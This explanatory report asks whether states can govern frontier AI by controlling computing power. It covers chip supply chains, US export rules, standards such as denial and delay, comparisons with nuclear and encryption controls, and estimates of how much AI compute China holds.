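# Can States Still Govern Frontier AI Through Control of Computing Power?

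## How can a state use computing power to govern AI?

Compute governance means using control over computing power to influence who builds artificial intelligence (AI) and on what terms. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, and the chips that supply it. Governments already practise compute governance by subsidising data centres, restricting chip sales to rival countries and asking for reports on very large AI projects. They focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because developers have so far needed enormous numbers of specialised chips to build it.

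*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what the systems can do, with no fixed threshold for model size or training compute, because such thresholds become outdated as AI advances. Lawmakers have still often preferred numerical thresholds, since officials can check a number more easily than a capability.

### Training, inference and weights

Developers make a modern AI model by training it. In this long computation, a program processes a vast amount of text, images or other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions improve. Running the finished model is called inference, and anyone with the weights and suitable chips can do it.

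Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it, which is called inference. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip), while a cluster of only a few can run the model. He puts the weights of the leading downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Inference still takes a great deal of compute in total, because a popular service runs many copies at once. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training.

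A state can use control of computing power to regulate a service with a billion users, because the service needs a large amount of hardware. It can do almost nothing this way to stop a small group from running one copy of a model, which needs far less. For this reason, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules on the use of AI cannot prevent the worst harms unless governments also regulate its development.

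### Counting compute

The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step. In October 2023 a US executive order required companies to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. That figure is an example of a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

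Stocks of chips need their own unit, because different chips work at different speeds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses the H100-equivalent. Epoch divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch calls the result an imperfect proxy, because chips' performance in real use differs from their specifications.

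US export rules use a third measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access, which means using chips located elsewhere, usually by renting them over the internet, sets a threshold of 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by TechCrunch that this equals about 750 H100s. One H100 thus counts for roughly 16,000 TPP, or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If 750 of them ran at that peak speed without a break, which no real cluster does, they would need a little over two years to perform 10^26 operations. Because a smaller cluster can perform the same number of operations by running for longer, limiting the size of a cluster is different from limiting the size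 of a training run.

### From design to data centre

Most of the leading AI chip designers are American (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD), and the main Chinese one is Huawei. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at more than 90%. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's figures, puts Nvidia's share of all AI computing power at just over 60%, with Google and Amazon accounting for most of the rest. The first figure excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which are not GPUs, so the newer figure is the better guide to how far the world's AI hardware depends on a single company.

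Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced chips, that foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. In 2020, according to Sastry and colleagues, TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced processes and Samsung of South Korea had the rest. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

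The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. This high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, US export controls on AI hardware concentrated on processors until December 2024, when new rules added the memory.

Finished chips go into servers, which go into data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market for this computing capacity outside China, and Oracle and CoreWeave are also large suppliers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and instead rent it from these companies. A model's developer, the owner of the chips and the data centre that houses them may therefore fall under three different governments.

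Barnett found that in August 2026 a small number of factories at the upstream end of this chain still produced virtually all high-end AI chips. He thinks new production is much easier to track than chips already sold.

### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. Sastry, Heim and their 17 co-authors compared these inputs on four properties, and compute scored highest on all four. They also rated the trained model.

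| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large amounts of compute are detectable because they take up space and use electricity. The paper's example is an Amazon supercomputer of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts even before networking and cooling. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that AI compute worldwide requires over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. Large facilities need permits and power connections, and most are easy to find on satellite images, though an operator could still hide one underground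 or inside another industrial site. Satellite images also do not show what the chips are computing, so a government that has found a data centre still depends on its operator to learn what happens there.

AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever possesses them can keep others from using them. A developer must possess a chip or rent one, and the possessor can always disconnect the network or the power. While a chip is running one customer's work, other customers also can't use it. Algorithms have neither property. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

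Compute is also quantifiable. Officials can count chips and test their specifications, which lets them write precise rules. For example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, set one licensing threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and required independent laboratories to test the chips. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts, for instance, vary by field and favour older researchers.

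The concentrated supply chain strengthens the other three properties, because a government that can direct a few companies can affect the whole market. In October 2022, the US restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment and software for making them, which put pressure on Chinese chipmaking at several points.

These ratings are the co-authors' judgements, not measurements, and later writers have questioned how much policy can rest on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that compute is easier to detect, withhold and measure than model capabilities or training data, but objects that policies based on this idea assume they are technically feasible without demonstrating it. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) is more hostile. It argues that governments keep relying on compute because it suits their existing export controls, and that they have slid from claiming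 compute is a bottleneck for frontier research to claiming it is a measure of danger, which is a very different claim. The last column of the table also points to a difficulty acknowledged in the original argument, which is that a state can find the building where a model is trained but may not be able to find the file that training produces.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for control over compute. One is visibility, which means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Cloud companies could verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute, as banks do with account holders, and report those customers to a regulator. Governments could also keep an international register of AI chips.

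Allocation means changing who gets compute and what they use it for. Public programmes in the United States and Britain already give academic researchers access to compute. More ambitiously, a government or an alliance could buy a large reserve of it, then release or withhold it to speed up or slow down AI development.

Enforcement includes both responding to violations and making rules hard to break. A cloud company could demand the results of a safety audit before a large deployment and cut off a customer who violated the terms. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues describe two more speculative ideas in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short summary of the longer paper. Manufacturers could sell chips that connect at high speed to only a small number of others, so that buyers could not build a cluster for frontier training. No such chips existed when Heim and colleagues wrote the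 summary. Several parties could also share cryptographic control of a "start switch" for risky training runs, similar to the locks on nuclear weapons.

Some of the proposals are much closer to ready than others. Heim and colleagues admit that many had been studied only superficially, and that readers have fair grounds for suspicion because some of the co-authors were OpenAI employees. They also warn that the same powers could expose private data and trade secrets or entrench authoritarian governments.

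### The warning about efficiency

The 2024 paper treats the advantages of compute as temporary. Control works best when a capability requires a lot of computation, the computation is expensive, and it has to happen in a large data centre. All three conditions are weakening. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations (3 to 60 times fewer each year, in estimates Barnett collects), and chip designers keep delivering more operations per dollar. Better methods of splitting a training run between sites could make a single large data centre unnecessary. Sastry and colleagues conclude that training to a given level of performance becomes "somewhat less governable" each year.

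They answer this worry by distinguishing absolute from relative capability. Matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, takes less compute over time, but as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, building the world's best model takes more, so the frontier stays with a few developers whom a state can regulate.

That answer works if the concern is who leads. It is less reassuring about a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability, because the hardware needed to reach that level keeps shrinking. Barnett's limiting case is a catastrophically dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer GPU. Some capabilities needed relatively little compute from the start. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that compute controls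 can sustain a gap between countries where extra performance always brings extra advantage, but only delay the country that is behind where a capability's value levels off.

### What states hold, and how capabilities spread

A state can have three kinds of territorial leverage over AI. The most direct comes from hardware on its own soil, which it can inspect, regulate or disconnect from the grid. Few states have much of this hardware. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of public cloud GPUs that divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

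Legal jurisdiction reaches further, because it follows companies and technology across borders. A state can make demands of a company headquartered on its territory even when the company's data centres are elsewhere. The United States also claims authority over some goods made entirely abroad if the maker used American designs, software or equipment, according to Mondaq. The remaining kind of leverage is market access. A state can make compliance with its rules a condition of doing business there, as the European Union does with its AI Act. It can do this without chips or developers of its own, but it gains no leverage over a developer that does not want its customers.

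Jurisdiction over a data centre is often split between states. If an American company operates a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, Malaysia can claim jurisdiction over the site, the United States over the operator and China over the customer. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) cautions that claiming jurisdiction does not by itself give a government control of the infrastructure.

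Against this leverage stands diffusion, the spread of AI capabilities to more actors and countries. (The US "AI Diffusion Rule" of January 2025, which the government never enforced, is a separate matter.) It has four main channels:

- Cheaper training. Gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a given capability requires with current methods, bring older frontier capabilities within reach of developers with fewer chips.
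- Rented compute. A company that cannot buy restricted chips may be able to use them in a third country. Chinese companies did so in parts of Southeast Asia before the November 2026 rule, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).
- Published weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. Theft of unpublished weights has much the same effect for the thief.
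- Distillation. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another and so acquires part of its ability without repeating the original training.

Only rented compute depends on large data centres that a government could find. More efficient training still needs chips, but perhaps too few for a government to notice. Published weights and model outputs cross borders as data.

Some people think the leverage states have within their own territory is enough to govern AI. They argue that building the most capable model takes more chips than a developer can easily hide, and that a few governments can direct the suppliers of those chips. In their view, efficiency gains do not change this, because the owners of the largest clusters can use the same gains to move further ahead.

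Opponents of controlling computing power argue that dangerous capabilities spread beyond the frontier because each one becomes cheaper to reproduce, and a finished model can be copied as a file to places where the original state has no power. They conclude that controlling chips can at best delay this spread, and that the burden falls most heavily on companies that were already willing to comply.

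## What would make this governance meaningful?

People can agree about what compute controls do and still disagree about whether they work. Suppose an export ban keeps a company from building a certain model for nine months. The ban has failed if the government wanted the company never to have the model, but it may have succeeded if the government wanted time to repair vulnerable software before the model spread. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's technological progress but cannot secure lasting US leadership, a conclusion that both critics and defenders of the controls could cite.

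### Five standards

At least five standards are in use, and each needs some details before anyone can test it.

Denial means that a particular actor cannot get a particular capability. A claim of denial should name the actor, because a ban that stops a criminal group may not stop a state with its own chip industry. It should also name a fixed capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help, because the meaning of "advanced AI" changes every year. Finally, it needs an end date so that it can be tested. The claim that no company in a certain country will train such a model before 2030 could be proved wrong, but the claim that the country "cannot get advanced AI" would be very hard to disprove.

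Delay means that an actor gets a capability later than it would have without the control. Testing for delay requires a named actor, a fixed capability and two dates, one with the control and one without it. Nobody can observe the second date, and the gap between a leading country and a follower is a poor substitute because the follower might have trailed anyway. The value of a delay also depends on what the time is for, since six months is of little use to a government that needs two years to prepare.

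Compute controls delay developers for less time when algorithms improve faster. If the compute that a capability requires falls by a factor *g* each year, a developer left with only 1/*R* of what it needs has to wait roughly ln *R* / ln *g* years. A tenfold shortage would last about two years if *g* is 3, the low end of Barnett's range, and just under seven months if *g* is 60, the high end. It would end sooner if the developer also acquired more chips.

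Visibility means that the state knows who is building what. A full definition also has to specify whose projects the state should know about (domestic companies, foreign ones, or foreign customers of domestic data centres) and how much it should know about the models' capabilities. Officials have more choices if a report arrives before a training run than if it arrives after the model's release. However, nobody can test a model before it is trained, so an early report can give its planned size but not what it will be able to do. Visibility also does not include the power to act, so a state could know about every large training run in the world and still be unable to stop any of them.

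Conditions are enforceable duties that a state can impose on developers, such as testing a model before release or protecting its weights from theft. Testing whether a state meets this standard requires specifying which developers owe the duty, which models trigger it and how long the state can enforce it. A duty is enforceable only if the developer cannot escape the penalty by moving abroad or doing without whatever the state withholds. If the penalty is loss of access to chips, the state can enforce the duty for as long as the developer needs those chips.

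The option to restrain means that the state could stop or slow development if it chose to. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most exact definition, which is that governments have kept the option if they would still have "the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions" if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. Under the regime he has in mind, states would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and verify that other states did the same.

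This standard covers more actors than the others, because for Barnett a catastrophically dangerous model built in any country would threaten every country. It also covers a broad range of capabilities. Barnett counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a system that could, or be modified to do either. The standard applies from today until governments decide to act, and then for as long as the restraint has to last. Governments could be meeting it even though they are not restraining AI now, because it concerns what they could do. This also makes it hard to test. Barnett describes several ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI, but admits that no reliable indicator would warn of a point of no return.

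### Why the capability has to be exact

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, by Alex Fogelson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a mathematical reason to be exact about the capability. In its model, two developers start with the same compute, C. One spends a constant sum on training each year and gains only from better chips and algorithms, so its effective compute after *t* years is a^t · C. The other also increases its spending exponentially and reaches b^t · C, where b is larger than a. Let P be a measure of performance that never falls as compute rises. Fogelson and colleagues call the measure "meek" if the gap P(b^t · C) − P(a^t · C) shrinks to zero over time and "mighty" if it does not.

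On any measure with an upper limit, the gap between richer and poorer developers eventually closes. A success rate on a fixed set of tasks, for example, cannot exceed 100%, so the poorer developer gets close enough to the limit that the remaining difference is negligible. On measures without a limit, given mild assumptions about the shape of the curve, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is the amount of compute. This function grows so slowly that squaring C adds only about 0.7 to it. Most unlimited measures grow faster, so the richer developer keeps a lead on them.

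The same difference in ability can look small or large depending on how it is measured. A model that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, that length doubles to about 138 steps. Someone who only needs single steps done well will hardly notice the change, but someone who wants long tasks done without supervision can delegate tasks twice as long with the same odds of success. Compute controls could therefore preserve a lead in long, unsupervised tasks but not in single steps.

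Many of the dangers that worry governments seem to arise once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Once a model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. Other dangers have no obvious limit, such as the number of targets someone can attack at once or the speed of an attack. A government that says it wants to deny "cyber capabilities" to an adversary could mean either kind, and its chances of success depend on which it means.

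These theorems describe the very long run. The gap on a meek measure usually widens before it narrows, and according to the paper, convergence may take a long time. The theorems also assume that the poorer developer's effective compute keeps growing exponentially, if more slowly. A government can therefore conclude from them that denial of a threshold capability will eventually fail, but not whether that will take one year or twenty.

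### The argument for obsolescence

The case against compute governance can be put as a short argument:

1. A state governs AI only if it controls who has a given capability.
2. Controls on compute cannot give a state that control for long.
3. Therefore, controls on compute are not governance of AI.

The second premise has good support. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling is widespread, that developers increasingly improve models without adding chips, and that small models gain value as people adopt them for specific uses. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the falling cost of a given level of performance the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic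 Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) states that compute governance could become ineffective if algorithms continue to improve at their current pace, and that only very tight caps on compute would slow that improvement dramatically.

Supporters of compute governance concede much of this. Sastry and colleagues suggest that such policies may influence when, to whom and for what purpose a capability becomes available, but not whether it becomes available at all.

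The conclusion still does not follow. If control lasts for three years, the premises show that governance ends after three years, not that it never existed. To reach the conclusion, a critic has to add that control counts only if it denies access permanently, a test few policies in any field would pass. A defender whose goal is delay can accept that control is temporary and ask what governments can do with the time. Pilz and colleagues propose using the period between a dangerous capability's discovery and its spread to test models, warn governments and build defences. For example, the most advanced models could find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They admit that this may not work in biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage even over defenders with better models. In that case, delay would postpone the harm but do little to reduce it.

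"Capability" can also mean either a fixed level of ability or the frontier. The second premise is less convincing for the frontier, because large developers can use the same efficiency gains to train better models. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. Unless performance reaches a ceiling, the developers that spend the most will tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Overseeing these developers therefore addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

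Alternatively, a defender can reject the first premise. A city governs its restaurants by inspecting kitchens and closing bad ones, although anyone can cook at home. Visibility and conditions similarly require the state to reach only the developers that matter most, even if others have the capability too. The comparison fails where a single user of a dangerous model could do enormous harm, since a bad meal at home makes only one family ill. I think it holds for ordinary commercial risks, which grow with the number of customers and make up most of what governments regulate about AI.

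A defender who appeals to the option to restrain cannot avoid the argument in this way. A government that wants to be able to stop development has to reach every serious developer, so the defender must show that the second premise is false, at least for the training of new models. Chatham House does not draw the argument's conclusion either. It recommends compute thresholds combined with limits on inference and checks on who rents computing power, because an adversary would find it harder to get around all three. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* likewise recommends combining caps with legal frameworks.

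### Compute as a proxy for danger

Even a state with perfect control of compute might be controlling the wrong thing. *The LLM Mirage*, by Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, makes this objection, mainly with military examples. Ukraine's armed forces use models with a few million weights, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. The paper also cites Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to locate radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. The Ukrainian example is stronger, since a dataset does not show that anyone has a working weapon. But no threshold for frontier training would catch either project.

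Gupta and Reddie add that a poor proxy makes policy unstable. The US Commerce Department announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule within four months of issuing it, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the government allowed sales of H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Officials had never defined the harm the controls should prevent, so nobody had to show that it had become less likely. Gupta and Reddie would define weaponization by intent and demonstrated capability, and test systems directly. For example, an evaluator might check whether a model can write a working exploit for vulnerable software, and the government would then adjust its chip thresholds based on the results.

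Compute is becoming a weaker guide to the abilities of large models too. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) lists three ways to improve a system without improving the underlying model: letting it compute for longer on each problem, surrounding it with better software, and giving it access to restricted assets. *Beyond Training* (2026) goes further, calling the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier".

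The usual reply is that compute can serve as a first screen. According to *Beyond Training*, much of the literature now accepts that training thresholds help select models for closer examination but cannot regulate AI on their own. Even Gupta and Reddie say that compute is not irrelevant. Regulators can also set different thresholds for different dangers. The 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained on biological sequence data above 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Systems that gain their abilities from more inference also still need chips. Barnett notes that if dangerous results took a great deal of inference, they might be possible only on large clusters that a state already monitored.

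The objection is close to decisive if the standard is denying an army a small targeting model. It is much weaker if the standard is visibility into frontier developers or setting conditions on them, because a threshold then only has to identify the right companies for officials to question.

### Governance or rivalry

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, objects that compute governance began as a way to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI and became a way to hold back China. The essay blames this change for large losses in the chip industry and a greater risk of war over Taiwan. It also claims that US policy has blocked an international safety regime, because no rules can be globally acceptable without China's participation.

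More recent US policy fits this account of the motive. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* describes the November 2026 rule as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips, renting them or having them made by foreign foundries. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published the following month, describes US policy as caught between making deals with China and enforcing its controls robustly. Neither course would let a Chinese developer earn access to chips by passing a safety test. Such controls can deny or delay a capability, but they impose no conditions on how the developer builds it.

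A rule with a selfish motive can still be governance, however. Governments regulate many industries partly for national advantage, and a rule that makes American cloud companies check their customers does govern those companies. The same enforcement methods could also serve other purposes. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that a cloud provider able to enforce an export control could, under different rules, provide the monitoring and graduated penalties that a shared pool of compute would need.

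Some supporters also argue that a national lead makes safety easier. American opponents of slowing down often say that China would catch up. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind and argues that they could not keep up without American help. If so, withholding that help might give the United States room to slow down. But the government would not have to slow down, and one that describes AI as a race may prefer to extend its lead.

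The Cairo Review overstates its claim that the controls block cooperation. By its own account, the international talks that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, a year after the first major chip controls, made much progress over 18 months. Chinese researchers also attended a safety meeting in Singapore in 2025, although no leading Chinese AI company did. The objection is stronger against the option to restrain, because Barnett's regime would need the United States and China to inspect each other's data centres, and years of export controls could make consent to those inspections harder to get. Barnett answers that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

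### Nuclear material and encryption

States have tried to control dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. Control of nuclear material slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without ending it. The United States largely abandoned its export controls on encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them.

Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment. Both turn a scarce physical input into something with peaceful and harmful uses, and both need expensive facilities that inspectors can monitor. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency keep records of mines, enrichment plants and enriched uranium, and inspectors check them. They pay particular attention to "breakout time", the shortest time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon.

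This system has a mixed record at denial. North Korea built its nuclear capacity partly through illegal supply networks, but no terrorist group has used a nuclear weapon. Sastry and colleagues give the system some credit for that, but they are cautious because terrorists may have failed for other reasons. The system does better on the remaining standards. It has slowed proliferation, inspections let governments see much of what other states are doing, and states that accept inspections take on duties that others can check. A long breakout time also gives governments a chance to intervene.

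Export controls could not keep strong encryption from anyone determined to get it, because people could send programs across borders as files and foreign programmers could write their own. *Restricting dangerous research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that the US government classified cryptography as a munition in 1954, which put it under the same export controls as tanks and missiles. By the 1960s companies wanted it for wire transfers, and by the 1990s ordinary internet commerce depended on it. The controls may have delayed strong encryption in some foreign products, because American companies sold weaker versions abroad. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and lifted most of the remaining restrictions in 2000.

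The main difference was that a nuclear weapon design is of little use without enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas a new user of encryption needs only a copy of the program. Far more businesses wanted strong encryption than wanted to enrich uranium, so encryption controls had powerful domestic opponents. The nuclear system also had the consent of many governments. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that the system adopted the instruments states would agree to rather than the most foolproof ones.

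AI resembles each case in some respects:

| | Nuclear material | Encryption software | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a new user needs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | A copy of the program | Many chips to train a model, or a copy of the weights and a few chips to run one |
| Makers of the controlled items | 6 to 59 for each dual-use item on the main international control list | Anyone able to write or copy the code | A single company at some steps of chipmaking |
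| Detection at a border | Radiation gives material away | Almost impossible | Chips are physical but give off no radiation |
| Commercial demand | Limited to a few industries | Very wide | Very wide |
| Treaty with international inspections | Yes | No | No |

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that the right governance model depends on the kind of AI. Nuclear-style governance may suit systems that pose serious risks, take substantial resources to acquire and use, and depend on physical assets that a state can monitor. For systems that are risky but easy to obtain, he suggests looking to the governance of genetic engineering and warns against copying the approach to encryption.

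An AI model can move from one of these categories to the other. While a company is training it, the model depends on a large, visible facility, much as enriched uranium does. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, the model spreads as easily as an encryption program. Sastry and colleagues consider this a significant limit of the nuclear comparison, because someone with the weights can skip the expensive training that the controls were meant to restrict.

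## How much restricted hardware still gets through?

Chinese companies use many advanced AI chips despite US export restrictions. By one estimate from late 2026, about three-fifths of the AI compute available to China came from foreign-designed chips. Some of these chips were legal when Chinese companies bought them, some are in data centres abroad, and the rest were smuggled in. Judging the controls therefore requires knowing how much compute comes from each source and how much China could make itself.

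### Limits, licences and lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which products need an export licence and for which destinations. An AI chip needs one for China if it exceeds certain performance limits. Since October 2023, the main limit has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, slightly less than that of the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020. The H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

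BIS can refuse an application, grant it or attach conditions. In January 2026 it began considering applications to sell China the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed but has more and faster memory. The exporter has to show that American buyers will not face shortages, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on China's use of foreign clouds. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with the controls.

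Other rules depend on the customer. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to receive US goods, and BIS put Huawei on it in 2019. A list of names misses any company that officials have not yet identified. In October 2023 BIS therefore extended the chip rules to cover exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this wording left it unclear whether a Chinese company could rent the same chips abroad. The November 2026 rule addresses that gap.

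The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to chips made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment derives from them. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American machines, so the rule covers TSMC and Samsung. In 2020 the United States used it to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

This rule works only if the foundry knows who its customer really is. In 2025 Huawei still had a stock of TSMC-made dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expected that stock to last about nine more months.

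### Three rounds of tightening

The October 2022 controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria estimates that Chinese customers bought A800s and H800s equivalent to about 155,000 H100s in the year before BIS restricted the two chips.

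In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and set stricter limits on arithmetic. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, or a TPP of roughly 2,400. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States began to require a licence in April 2025. Together they matched the arithmetic speed of only about 224,000 H100s. But the H20 has very fast memory, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference, the running of finished models. The limits on arithmetic therefore restrained training much more than inference.

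The December 2024 controls added high-bandwidth memory, which has since become the main constraint on China's own chip production.

### Where China's compute comes from

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published the most detailed recent estimate in October 2026. It counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely, for a total of about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the breakdown and presents the total as a forecast for the end of 2026, while ServerNews describes it as the amount China has today. The breakdown supports Heffernan's reading because it includes a full year of Chinese production for 2026.

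ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate used the same approach and came to 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Zakaria worked out legal purchases from company filings and Epoch AI's sales data. For smuggling, he took an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and extended it to 2025 with a simulation. Remote access made up more than a third of his total, which leaves less than a million for Chinese-made chips.

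| Source of compute, in H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | IFP for end of 2026, as Heffernan reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | Under 1 million | 1.7 million |
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | 0.85 million |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | About 1 million |
| Remote access | Over 0.9 million | About 1 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 4.6 million |

Most of the difference between the totals comes from chips inside China, and very little comes from remote access. Much of the gap in Chinese-made chips arises because the estimates are for different dates. IFP put the stock at 743,000 at the end of 2025 and expected another 986,000 during 2026.

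Legal imports also grew during the year, although probably not because of the H200. The Chinese government told its companies to hold off buying it to protect the country's own chip industry. They bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards instead, 80,000 Hours reports. These cards, made for gaming and design work, fall just below the limits. The Hindustan Times reports that many H200s are said to be in storage in Hong Kong, so legal imports could rise quickly if Beijing let companies buy them.

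The rest of the difference comes from smuggling, where the two estimates have different dates and may also make different assumptions.

A second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated the country's computing power from the work its chips do. Corvino estimated that chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services needed the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. He assumed chips in service do useful work 55% of the time, which raised the number to 431,000.

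For training, he started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He added 50% because he suspected under-reporting, then scaled up the total to cover other developers and failed experiments. This came to 298 million H100-hours a year. A chip that trains models for four months a year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so China would need about 128,000 such chips.

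These figures add up to about 560,000 chips. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are in service at any time, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet online. That assumption multiplied the total by five, to 2.8 million.

The two ChinaTalk authors compared numbers only after they had finished, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino estimates that 10% to 30% of the chips are in service. His total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. His method shows that 2.8 million is plausible, but it could have supported IFP's higher figure almost as well. Zakaria claims only that their number is correct within an order of magnitude.

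ChinaTalk has since raised its estimate of China's compute. Its new model, in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, puts remote access at about a fifth of the total in November 2026. That share is roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents in rented clusters, which implies a total of around 6 million. The share fell from more than a third, although the amount of remote access did not fall, because the estimate for chips inside China grew faster.

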